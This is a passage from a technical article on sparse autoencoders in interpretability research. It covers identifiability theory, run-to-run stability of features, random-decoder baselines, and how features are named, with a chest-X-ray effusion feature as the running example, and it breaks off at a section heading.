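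Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing signals from few measurements, has a condition that excludes such cases. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property if, for some small δ,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most a given number of non-zero entries. In words, multiplying a sparse code by the dictionary barely changes its length, so any small group of directions behaves almost like a set of perpendicular axes.

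If the condition holds for 2k entries with δ below 1, each x has at most one code that uses k or fewer directions. Suppose z and z′ are two such codes for the same x. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and D(z − z′) = 0. The condition then gives (1 − δ)‖z − z′‖² ≤ 0, so z and z′ are equal. In the example, the two codes differ by (1, 1, −0.745, −0.745), which has a length of about 1.76. D maps this difference to zero, so the dictionary fails the condition.

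### Why a stable dictionary is not enough

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) applied this theory to SAEs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs, given unlimited data, produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. Anyone can train twice and compare the results, but nobody knows the "true" directions in a real network, so the definition doesn't refer to them.

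Both halves of the definition are necessary. Their Theorem 3.2 states that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder can be replaced by a different one that reconstructs every input equally well but activates different directions on some of them. The proof builds two pairs of directions in one plane, much like d₁ to d₄ above. Two runs could therefore learn the same dictionary and still assign different features to a particular film.

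The restricted isometry property would prevent this, but it is impractical to check. With 4,096 directions and 40 active at a time, two codes can involve 80 directions, and there are more than 10¹⁶⁹ ways to choose 80. Nelson and colleagues relax the condition to cover only combinations that occur in the data. They take two random inputs, pool the directions active in either into a set S, and require the inequality to hold for codes that use only directions in S. To measure how far the directions in S are from perpendicular, they use the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S, which would all equal 1 if the directions were perpendicular. For d₃ and d₄ alone, the eigenvalues are 0.2 and 1.8.

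Theorem 3.6 states that two SAEs that meet the relaxed condition have nearly the same dictionary and codes, and that the difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem also assumes that each direction has two inputs whose codes share only that direction, and that no two directions always occur together. If effusion and an enlarged heart always appeared together, the SAE would not need separate directions for them. The codes must also vary enough in size. When the researchers later formalised the proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, they found that their original assumption about size was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

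The theorem also requires very accurate reconstruction of every input. With 40 active directions and inputs of length 1, the proof allows an error of less than 1 per cent of the input's length, even if the directions are perpendicular. The SAEs the researchers trained on real networks had typical errors of roughly 40 to 50 per cent (the square root of their mean squared error). The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover those SAEs, though it does suggest what to improve in an SAE.

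### The identifiable SAE and its measured gains

The starting point is the TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest entries of the code. Nelson and colleagues make three changes to it.

- They allow negative entries and keep the k largest in absolute size. A standard SAE often learns a direction and its near opposite separately, which wastes capacity and violates the isometry condition.
- They add a penalty on the eigenvalue measure described above. An SAE with these two changes is their "identifiable SAE", or iSAE.
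- In a further variant, they replace the single-step encoder with one that refines the code five times, because finding a good sparse code is hard even when the dictionary is fixed.

They trained several SAEs with different seeds, paired each direction in one run with a direction in another, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. To compare the codes, they divided the number of directions active in both runs by the number active in either. The table gives results for synthetic data with random true directions, for the small language model Pythia-160M, and for DINOv2, an image model trained without labels.

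| Data | Measure | TopK | Negative entries allowed | iSAE | iSAE with five-step encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Reconstruction error | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.001 |
| Synthetic | Dictionary similarity | 0.606 | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic | Code overlap | 0.113 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.148 |
| Pythia-160M | Dictionary similarity | 0.813 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.797 |
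| Pythia-160M | Code overlap | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.526 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | Reconstruction error | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.237 | 0.191 |
| DINOv2 | Dictionary similarity | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.846 | 0.807 |
| DINOv2 | Code overlap | 0.519 | 0.524 | 0.585 | 0.356 |

The changes work almost perfectly on synthetic data. Allowing negative entries was enough to stabilize the dictionary, but not the codes. Applying a separate sparse coding algorithm to the same dictionaries raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914. The simple encoder was therefore the bottleneck, and switching to the five-step encoder removed it.

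The results on real networks are mixed. On Pythia, most of the improvement in overlap came from allowing negative entries. The resulting overlap of 0.631 means that two runs share about 31 of their 40 active directions, compared with 23 for TopK. Adding the isometry penalty reduced the overlap on Pythia but raised it on DINOv2. The five-step encoder reconstructed best on both networks but had the lowest overlap. According to the paper's abstract, the new design lowers reconstruction error and improves stability, but on real activity neither version clearly achieved both. The five-step version did agree better than TopK on the sizes of Pythia's code entries. The researchers suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, which would be a problem of optimisation rather than the encoder's capacity, but they haven't shown this.

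### Sparse coding without an encoder

If a quick encoder gives poor codes, one remedy is to do without it. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes ConSDL, which solves a small optimisation problem for every input. It looks for the non-negative code that minimises the usual reconstruction error plus the λ penalty, using 30 steps of a standard algorithm in the paper's timing tests. Because the λ penalty makes all entries too small, ConSDL then keeps the chosen directions and refits their sizes without the penalty. It updates the dictionary only after this refit, with an added penalty on directions that are active together and nearly parallel. This added penalty has a similar effect to the isometry penalty in iSAE.

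The synthetic tests had 768 dimensions and between 3,072 and 12,288 true directions, with about 60 active at a time. Directions were equally common in some tests, while in others a few were far more common than the rest. ConSDL recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings. A TopK SAE matched the true dictionary well with 3,072 equally common directions (similarity 0.98) but not with 12,288 (0.18). Recomputing the SAE's codes after training improved them only in the first case, so good codes are needed while the dictionary is being learned.

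The gains on real networks were smaller. Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on two language models and two image models, at three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. On average, ConSDL's dictionary similarity between seeds was 0.84, and the correlation between the codes of matched directions was 0.78. These figures are 17.6 and 35.9 per cent above the average of the six SAEs, but only 1.9 and 13.3 per cent above the best SAE on each measure.

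Surprisingly, iSAE did worse than plain TopK on codes in this comparison, with an average correlation of 0.43 against 0.69. But in another table in the same paper, which covers the largest dictionary on the image model CLIP, iSAE did better, with 0.59 against 0.50. The two tables probably compute the correlation differently, because 0.59 is far above iSAE's reported average for CLIP (0.40, with little variation between settings). This evidence is not enough to rank iSAE below TopK.

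ConSDL is also slow. With the largest dictionary on Pythia-160M, training took about ten times as long per token as for a TopK SAE, and computing a code afterwards took about 22 times as long. All four networks are small, and it is unknown whether the gains carry over to models with billions of parameters.

### How sparse is sparse enough?

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It assumes that a network compresses n true features x into fewer dimensions as x_p = Wx, and that an SAE is used to recover x. Under certain conditions on the geometry of the features, it proves that the encoder of an optimal SAE is the transpose of W, so the SAE returns Wᵀx_p with negative entries set to zero.

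One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, while the second and third share the other dimension with opposite signs. If the true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the network holds only (0.5, 0.2), because the last two nearly cancel. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing.

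This failure doesn't show up in the reconstruction error, because the code (0.5, 0.2, 0) reproduces the network's activity exactly. A better encoder wouldn't help, and because this code has fewer active features than the true one, a method that looks for the sparsest code, as ConSDL tries to do, would return the same wrong answer.

Cui and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears under extreme sparsity, when the probability that any given feature is zero approaches 1. Inputs then almost never have two active features, so nothing cancels. If the SAE has as many features as there are true ones, the correct solution is also unique in that limit. Chest films from a hospital ward are unlikely to be this sparse, because many patients have an effusion, an enlarged heart and a drain at the same time.

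Cui and colleagues conclude that full recovery is mathematically impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. That seems too strong as a claim about sparse methods in general. In ConSDL's synthetic tests, recovery was almost perfect even with about 60 features active at once. The results differ largely because those tests used random directions in 768 dimensions, which are nearly perpendicular, whereas the dictionary in Cui and colleagues' example contains two exactly opposite directions. Their theorems also concern an SAE that computes its code in a single pass. Recovery depends on both how many features are active and how distinct their directions are, which the restricted isometry condition measures together.

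Their own remedy is to reweight the reconstruction error so that dimensions shared by many features count for less. They tested this on Pythia-160M with a score for how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from a short description, and the score rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. But the score measures how easy the features are to describe, and real networks have no known true features to check them against.

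### From repeatable features to true factors and familiar concepts

A method that gives the same features on every run may give the wrong ones. Principal component analysis, for example, would return the same mixture of fluid and heart size every time. Nelson and colleagues point out that two different accounts of a network's mechanism can't both be right, so disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement.

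In synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary and 0.99 with recovery of the true codes, across methods and settings. However, they built the data from sparse sums of directions, so the assumption behind every method was correct. They caution that agreement between seeds does not by itself establish that a method has found the true features, and they acknowledge that some concepts in real networks may not correspond to single directions.

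The theorems concern the variables that generated the data, which may not be concepts that experts use. For a chest X-ray, these variables include the tube voltage, the patient's posture and the pressure in the veins, as well as the findings in a report. The experiments also give little reason to expect more stable features to be closer to familiar concepts. When Nelson and colleagues tested how well a few features could identify labelled concepts in text, their four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909, even though their stability, measured by code overlap, ranged from 0.375 to 0.631.

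Stable features may also be more specific than the usual vocabulary. On CLIP, Choi and colleagues found that one "golden retriever" direction in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, for things like fur, tails and muzzle shape. A similar split on chest films might produce one direction for the curved upper edge of the fluid and another for the blunted angle between the ribs and the diaphragm, both of which radiologists look for. A third direction could recur just as reliably but track a pattern of grey that radiologists have not named.

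## Testing whether the features come back and beat random ones

After training an SAE on chest films and finding an effusion feature, a researcher can check whether the feature recurs and whether it beats a random one before showing it to a radiologist. Both checks take computing time rather than expert time, and the first needs no labels.

### How to match two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary are in arbitrary order. The effusion feature may be number 12 in one run and number 9,041 in the next, so one has to pair features across runs before comparing them.

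1. Train the SAE again on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every direction in the first dictionary and every direction in the second. It is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.
3. Pair each feature in one run with exactly one in the other, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this pairing.
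4. Count the pairs whose similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7.

Suppose that each run has only three features, with these similarities:

| | P (run 2) | Q (run 2) | R (run 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (run 1) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B (run 1) | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| C (run 1) | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

A clearly belongs with P. Pairing B with Q and C with R then gives a total similarity of 2.22, while pairing B with R and C with Q gives 2.20, so the first pairing is better. Its similarities are 0.95, 0.72 and 0.55. Two of the three features come back at a threshold of 0.7, but only one does at 0.8. One could therefore report 67 per cent agreement, 33 per cent agreement or an average similarity of 0.74 for the same two runs.

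C is closer to Q than to R, but Q is already matched to another feature. Some researchers drop the one-to-one rule and match each feature to its nearest neighbour, which would raise C's similarity to 0.65. The choice of rule rarely matters in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and found nearly identical sets of matched features.

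A threshold of 0.7 is far above chance in a large network. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction has a similarity of only about 0.14. The chance level rises as the number of dimensions falls, so matching against a random dictionary is also worthwhile for a small network. Reporting several thresholds also helps. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, trains three SAEs per network and reports the share of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 alongside the average. It describes an average of about 0.35 as low consistency.

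### Why published figures differ so much

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of the test. They matched features between two SAEs once by direction and once by encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active. They counted a feature as shared only if both methods matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. For two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared.

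Adding more training runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a run still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might never have found the country-name feature.

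Larger dictionaries and more active features per input lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with the λ penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did, even at equal sparsity.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) came to a more hopeful conclusion in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They also trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, and the average similarity of matched features was 0.80. This doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the features came back, because the average would be about 0.80 whether every pair had a similarity of 0.80 or a third of the pairs were identical and the rest fell just short of 0.7.

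The use of an average explains only part of the gap. In a breakdown by Song and colleagues, 83 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so most of their features had a fairly close partner. They compared only the directions, not the encoder weights, used dictionaries half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, and chose the settings for each type of SAE that gave the highest agreement. All three choices tend to raise the figure. They also trained on far less text, which should have lowered it, and the two teams took activity from different places in the network. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes.

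The two teams also disagree about architecture. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones with the λ penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues, whose results support Paulo and Belrose, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and then compared other designs. For each feature, they counted how many other runs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. In the table, a stable feature came back in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and an unstable one in at most 5 per cent. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the network's activity that the SAE reproduces.

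| Type of SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with λ penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained at several sparsity levels | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The standard SAE is the most stable but reconstructs worst. Song and colleagues' data suggest that their standard SAE did badly because many of its features were hardly ever active, and rare features agree poorly between runs. In their TopK SAE, features active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. A feature for a finding that appears on one chest film in a hundred thousand may well have the same problem, even if a radiologist could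 see the finding clearly.

### What happens to the features that don't return

The unstable features in GPT-2 were mostly minor ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring, such as a fragment of a word, for 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones. Stable features more often corresponded to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related words. Gerasimov and colleagues also removed features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the unstable ones still worsened GPT-2's predictions much less.

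The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the network's activity, so they were not just noise. This resembles rotating the axes for fluid and heart size, where two different pairs of axes describe the same plane. The team reproduced the effect in synthetic data with 32 dimensions and 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 came back in almost every run, while a feature learned from the plane came back about a quarter of the time. This shows that rotation can cause instability, though it may not explain every unstable feature in GPT-2.

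Spare capacity may also cause low agreement between runs. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 directions to learn 80 true features, its directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. An SAE with more directions than it needs can learn several acceptable versions of one feature, and each run may learn different ones. Runs can therefore disagree even when each has a good match for every true feature.

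Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, changed the size of the dictionary instead of just the seed. In two models that turn text into vectors, they found that about 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 features. This is compatible with the finding that larger dictionaries overlap less, because 70 per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or about 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. The common features can persist while most of a large dictionary changes from run to run.

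### Does more data help?

More training data makes features more stable, but some still seem to be unstable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activity and used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to match each one to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one common design, BatchTopK, on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of matched features rose from 2 per cent to 17 and then 29 per cent. For a standard SAE it rose from 28 to 41 and then 47 per cent. Reconstruction came close to the reference with much less data, so a low reconstruction error is little evidence that the features have settled.

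This is a weaker test than retraining with a new seed. In two of the three pairs of matched features that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries (2,782 and 1,507). With at least 16,384 features to choose from, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence and suggests that the runs began from the same random weights. If so, dictionaries trained from independent seeds would probably agree less. Paulo and Belrose give a similar warning about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Its creators told them that every SAE in it started from the same seed.

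Gerasimov and colleagues did change the seed, and trained on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent. The share of stable features was still rising at the end, but more and more slowly. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem allows for such a plateau, because it guarantees that the features will converge with more data only if they are identifiable and training reaches the best solution.

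Retraining on a different kind of data is a harder test than retraining on more of the same kind. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that any two shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent. For chest films, a similar test would be to retrain on another hospital's archive, where a feature that depended on the first hospital's scanner should disappear.

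### A synthetic test with 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether SAEs find the right features in artificial data, where the true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with exactly 3,200 features and 20 active at a time, matching the data in a way no one would know how to do for a real network. To measure recovery, they found the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary to each true direction.

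In the easier setting, where all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which uses nested dictionaries) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true features at a similarity above 0.8.

In the more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. The frequencies used in the experiment imply that the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activations, which helps explain how an SAE can reproduce much of the data without learning the rarer ones.

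The true features here occur independently of one another, unlike findings on a film. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on an existing benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions. Its advantage did not carry over to a real language model, where TopK, like the other designs, scored little better than the random baselines described next.

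### Frozen baselines on real language models

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so the same team asked whether a trained SAE at least outperforms one that is partly random. They built three baselines, mainly on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features:

- The frozen decoder keeps every direction in the dictionary at its random starting value and trains only the encoder.
- The frozen encoder keeps the encoder weights random and trains the directions and the activation thresholds.
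- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move during training, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at or above 0.8.

They scored each SAE on explained variance, interpretability, probing and causal editing. For interpretability, they measured how well a language model could use an automatic description of a feature to predict which of 100 new texts would activate it. For probing, they chose the single feature that best separated two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately it classified them. For causal editing, they moved part of the code for one city into the code for another. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language that people in Paris speak.

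According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The best baseline reached 0.79 on explained variance, against 0.85 for trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, not passing a verdict on SAEs themselves.

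### How random are the random baselines?

The headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline reaches both figures. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder.

The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because a cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts out perpendicular to some useful direction can turn until its similarity to it is 0.6. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.09 to that useful direction. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of pointing exactly along a given true feature, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to score well.

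Their additional runs show how much this freedom matters. The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active features. The second column lists the highest similarity a direction can reach with a target perpendicular to its starting point.

| Required similarity to random start | Highest similarity to target | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
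| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The fully frozen decoder's reconstruction leaves 57 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 15 per cent for the trained SAE. Drawing the random directions from a distribution shaped like the network's real activity reduces this to 43 per cent, but then the directions contain some information from the data. Causal editing also becomes much less effective when the directions are fully frozen.

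The editing score is also hard to interpret because it averages whether the target fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would fail completely on the first and succeed completely on the second, scoring about 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The fully frozen decoder's 0.562 is therefore only slightly better than no edit, while the trained SAE's 0.720 is clearly better. On Llama, and on a later layer of Gemma, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so we can learn very little about trained or frozen SAEs from those comparisons.

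The word "match" also needs qualifying. In the appendix's statistical tests, trained SAEs were significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each condition had only three seeds, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the two kinds were equal.

Much of the criticism still holds, however. Probing scores hardly depend on how far the directions can move, and a frozen decoder scores within 0.03 of the trained SAE. Directions with a similarity of at least 0.95 to their random starting points still give an editing score of 0.681. The interpretability scores are the most worrying for anyone who relies on automatic names, because the soft-frozen decoder scores nearly as well as the trained SAE. The paper gives no average for the fully frozen decoder, but about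 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

Another baseline trains SAEs on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with Pythia models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). In many settings, the scores for reconstruction and automatic description were similar to those from trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same for descriptions when they randomised GPT-2, but the share of features that remained stable when they retrained with new seeds was far lower.

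Features from the soft-frozen decoder should also fail to come back after retraining. If two such SAEs start from different seeds and a direction in each turns as far as it can towards the same target, the similarity between the two directions would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual threshold. The high agreement that Song and colleagues measured therefore suggests that many directions in their SAEs had moved far from their random starting points.

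### What to conclude from a pass or a failure

A feature that returns in nearly every run doesn't depend on the random seed, but it could still detect the drain rather than the fluid, because the same films contain drains in every run. If a paper presents a feature from a single run, the reader can't assume that it would return. The published shares of features that return range from 30 to about 80 per cent, though the share was only 21 per cent in one model of clinical records.

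A feature that fails to return may still reflect something real in the network. It could be one of several equally good axes for the same region, one of several versions of the same feature, or simply rare. Checking whether the unstable features of two runs cover the same region would help identify the first case. As a further check, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends comparing how removing each of two matched features affects the network's output, since similar directions need not have similar effects. Still, a failure to return rules out treating the feature as a fixed part of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

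If an SAE clearly beats the frozen baselines on a measure, training its directions has made a difference that the measure can detect. Korznikov and colleagues recommend interpreting the gap separately for each measure instead of giving one overall verdict. If there is no gap, the score can't support a claim that the SAE has learned meaningful features, but the features may still be meaningful. A random direction in a trained network's activity can carry real information about effusion, because the network has already extracted much of that information from its input.

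These baselines compare whole dictionaries, but a user usually cares about one feature, picked because it did best out of thousands. Suppose we take 100 films with an effusion and 100 without, and score each feature by how often it is higher on a film with an effusion than on one without, so that 0.5 is chance. If all 16,384 features were pure noise, the best would be expected to score about 0.66. Picking the feature on one set of films and scoring it on another removes this kind of luck. But a search through thousands of random directions can still find a good feature, because some of them really do vary with effusion. The effusion feature should therefore be compared with the best of an equal number of frozen features, picked and scored using the same two sets of films.

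## Naming a feature and testing the name with experts

Suppose the effusion feature has reappeared in every run and outperformed the best random feature. It is still identified only by its number in the dictionary, 9,041. Naming it "pleural effusion" adds a claim about films that nobody has looked at yet.

### How features get their names

The simplest way to name a feature is to sort the films by its value and look for what the top twenty or so have in common. This takes a radiologist a few minutes per feature, which is too slow for a dictionary of 16,384, so many researchers now have a language model name each feature from its top examples.

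Renzulli and colleagues named features with MedGemma, a medical model from Google that takes both images and text. For each feature, they gave it the 15 films that activated the feature most and 15 from the middle of its activation range. Their prompt asked for a concept as specific as possible, told the model to be "precise and creative", and allowed it to ignore films that didn't fit. These instructions let the model find a name for almost any set of films.

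Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, named features of medical texts more cautiously. They also showed MedGemma two passages where the feature was inactive, asked for the simplest explanation that fit every example, and told it to say so if the examples had no topic in common.

One can also name text features without a language model. Bouchacourt and Brison listed the words that are common in a feature's top passages but rare elsewhere. For one feature, this gave "bone, osteomyelitis, cells, bone grafts, recognised", and MedGemma's name for the same feature was "bone".

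If the films have annotations, one can name the feature after the label with which it has the highest correlation. This method can only find concepts that have labels. In an archive with labels for effusions but not for drains, a drain feature would probably be named "effusion".

Renzulli and colleagues used such correlations to measure how specific their features were. They converted each feature's correlations with the labels, ignoring sign, into shares p that add up to 1, and computed the entropy −Σ p log₂ p. The average was 2.25 for the SAE and 2.38 for the raw activity of MedCLIP. Correlations spread evenly over 4.8 and 5.2 labels would give the same values, so the average SAE feature is only slightly more specific than a raw one. The measure also ignores how strong the correlations are, so a feature whose highest correlation is 0.02 can look as specific as one that reaches 0.8.

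### When a name holds only for the strongest examples

Suppose an archive has 10,000 films, and 500 of them show an effusion. The feature is active (above zero) on 400 films, and 300 of those show an effusion. The precision of the name is the share of those 400 films that match it, which is 300/400, or 75 per cent. Its recall is the share of all matching films on which the feature is active, which is 300/500, or 60 per cent.

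All of the top 20 films show an effusion, so anyone who named the feature from those films would see nothing wrong with the name. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. The name matches the feature's activity on 97 per cent of all films, but it would match on 95 per cent even if the feature were never active.

Suppose that 96 of the 100 films that activate a feature most strongly show an effusion, but only 204 of the other 300 do. Counting only the top 100 would raise precision to 96 per cent and lower recall to 19 per cent. A feature's name should therefore be given with an activation threshold.

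Someone should then look at the 100 active films without a recorded effusion. Some labels may be wrong, so a radiologist should reread these films without knowing why they were chosen. If 40 of them turn out to show a little fluid, the precision is really 85 per cent. Other films may show something that looks similar, such as a collapsed lower lobe or pneumonia at the base of the lung, in which case a broader name would be more accurate. The feature may also respond to how the film was taken, for instance with the patient lying down, or to something that often accompanies an effusion, such as a drain. To check for the drain, one can split the archive by both findings:

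| | Films | Feature active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and drain | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Effusion, no drain | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Drain, no effusion | 300 | 70 | 23% |
| Neither | 9,200 | 30 | 0.3% |

In this example, the feature responds to both fluid and drains. Fluid makes it far more likely to be active, but so does a drain, with or without fluid, so "effusion" is only part of the right name. Before settling on this, one should compare films with similar amounts of fluid, because patients with drains may simply have larger effusions.

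The 200 effusions the feature missed also need checking. They may all be small, or all on the left side, and other features in the dictionary may cover them.

### Alignment with a person's vocabulary

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) worked out what conditions a feature must meet before a person's word for a concept can safely be used for it. They describe naming as a kind of game in which a person has one knob for each concept in their vocabulary and sees the machine's features on a display. The person turns the knob for fluid, sees which feature moves and names that feature "fluid".

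This works if two conditions hold. The feature must not mix concepts: as long as the fluid stays the same, the feature stays the same, even if someone forcibly changes everything else. It must also be monotonic, so that more fluid always moves it in the same direction on average. In symbols,

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

where M_j is the feature, G_π(j) is the one concept it follows, N_j is noise and μ_j is a function that, averaged over the noise, only rises or only falls. Marconato and colleagues call features that meet both conditions aligned. The drain-sensitive feature fails the no-mixing condition, because adding a drain raises it even when the fluid is unchanged.

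They prove that the no-mixing condition is equivalent to disentanglement, so a disentangled feature need not be monotonic. Suppose a feature depends only on the volume of fluid v, between 0 and 1,000 millilitres, and equals 1 − |v − 500|/500. It rises from 0 to 1 at 500 millilitres, then falls back to 0. The feature is disentangled because no other concept affects it. But a value of 0.5 could mean 250 or 750 millilitres, and a radiologist who sorted films by this feature to find the largest effusions would find medium-sized ones at the top.

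Another reason disentanglement isn't enough is that the factors that produced the data, such as the tube voltage, may not be concepts that a given person uses. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", a word that a doctor may need in an explanation but a patient may not understand. A feature can therefore be aligned with one person's vocabulary but not another's.

Training with labels doesn't guarantee alignment either. In one of their examples, a network learns the shape and size of a figure from full annotations, with the figure always in the centre of the image. When the figures are later moved towards the corners, the shape and size features can be used to predict, better than chance, which corner a figure is near. They call this concept leakage and prove that aligned features don't have it. The corresponding check for the effusion feature is whether, among films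 with the same amount of fluid, the feature's value helps predict which patients have a drain.

Alignment is a strict standard, and Marconato and colleagues accept that people can communicate without fully meeting it. It may be enough for alignment to hold approximately, or only for the values that occur in practice. They also allow a group of features to jointly represent a group of related concepts, provided that a person can follow how the two groups change together. If an SAE spreads effusion over six directions, the name "effusion" might fit the six together even though it fits none of them alone.

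They also estimate how many labelled examples are needed to match features with concepts. For 14 findings that are each present or absent, about 14 examples are enough if the features are already aligned with the findings, because changing each finding once identifies its feature. If the features are an arbitrary scrambling of the findings, matching them can take up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) examples. The labels should come from the people who will use the names, which rules out crowd workers for medical concepts.

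In practice, nobody has a knob for the fluid in a patient's chest, so researchers test names on existing cases.

### What five medical experts found

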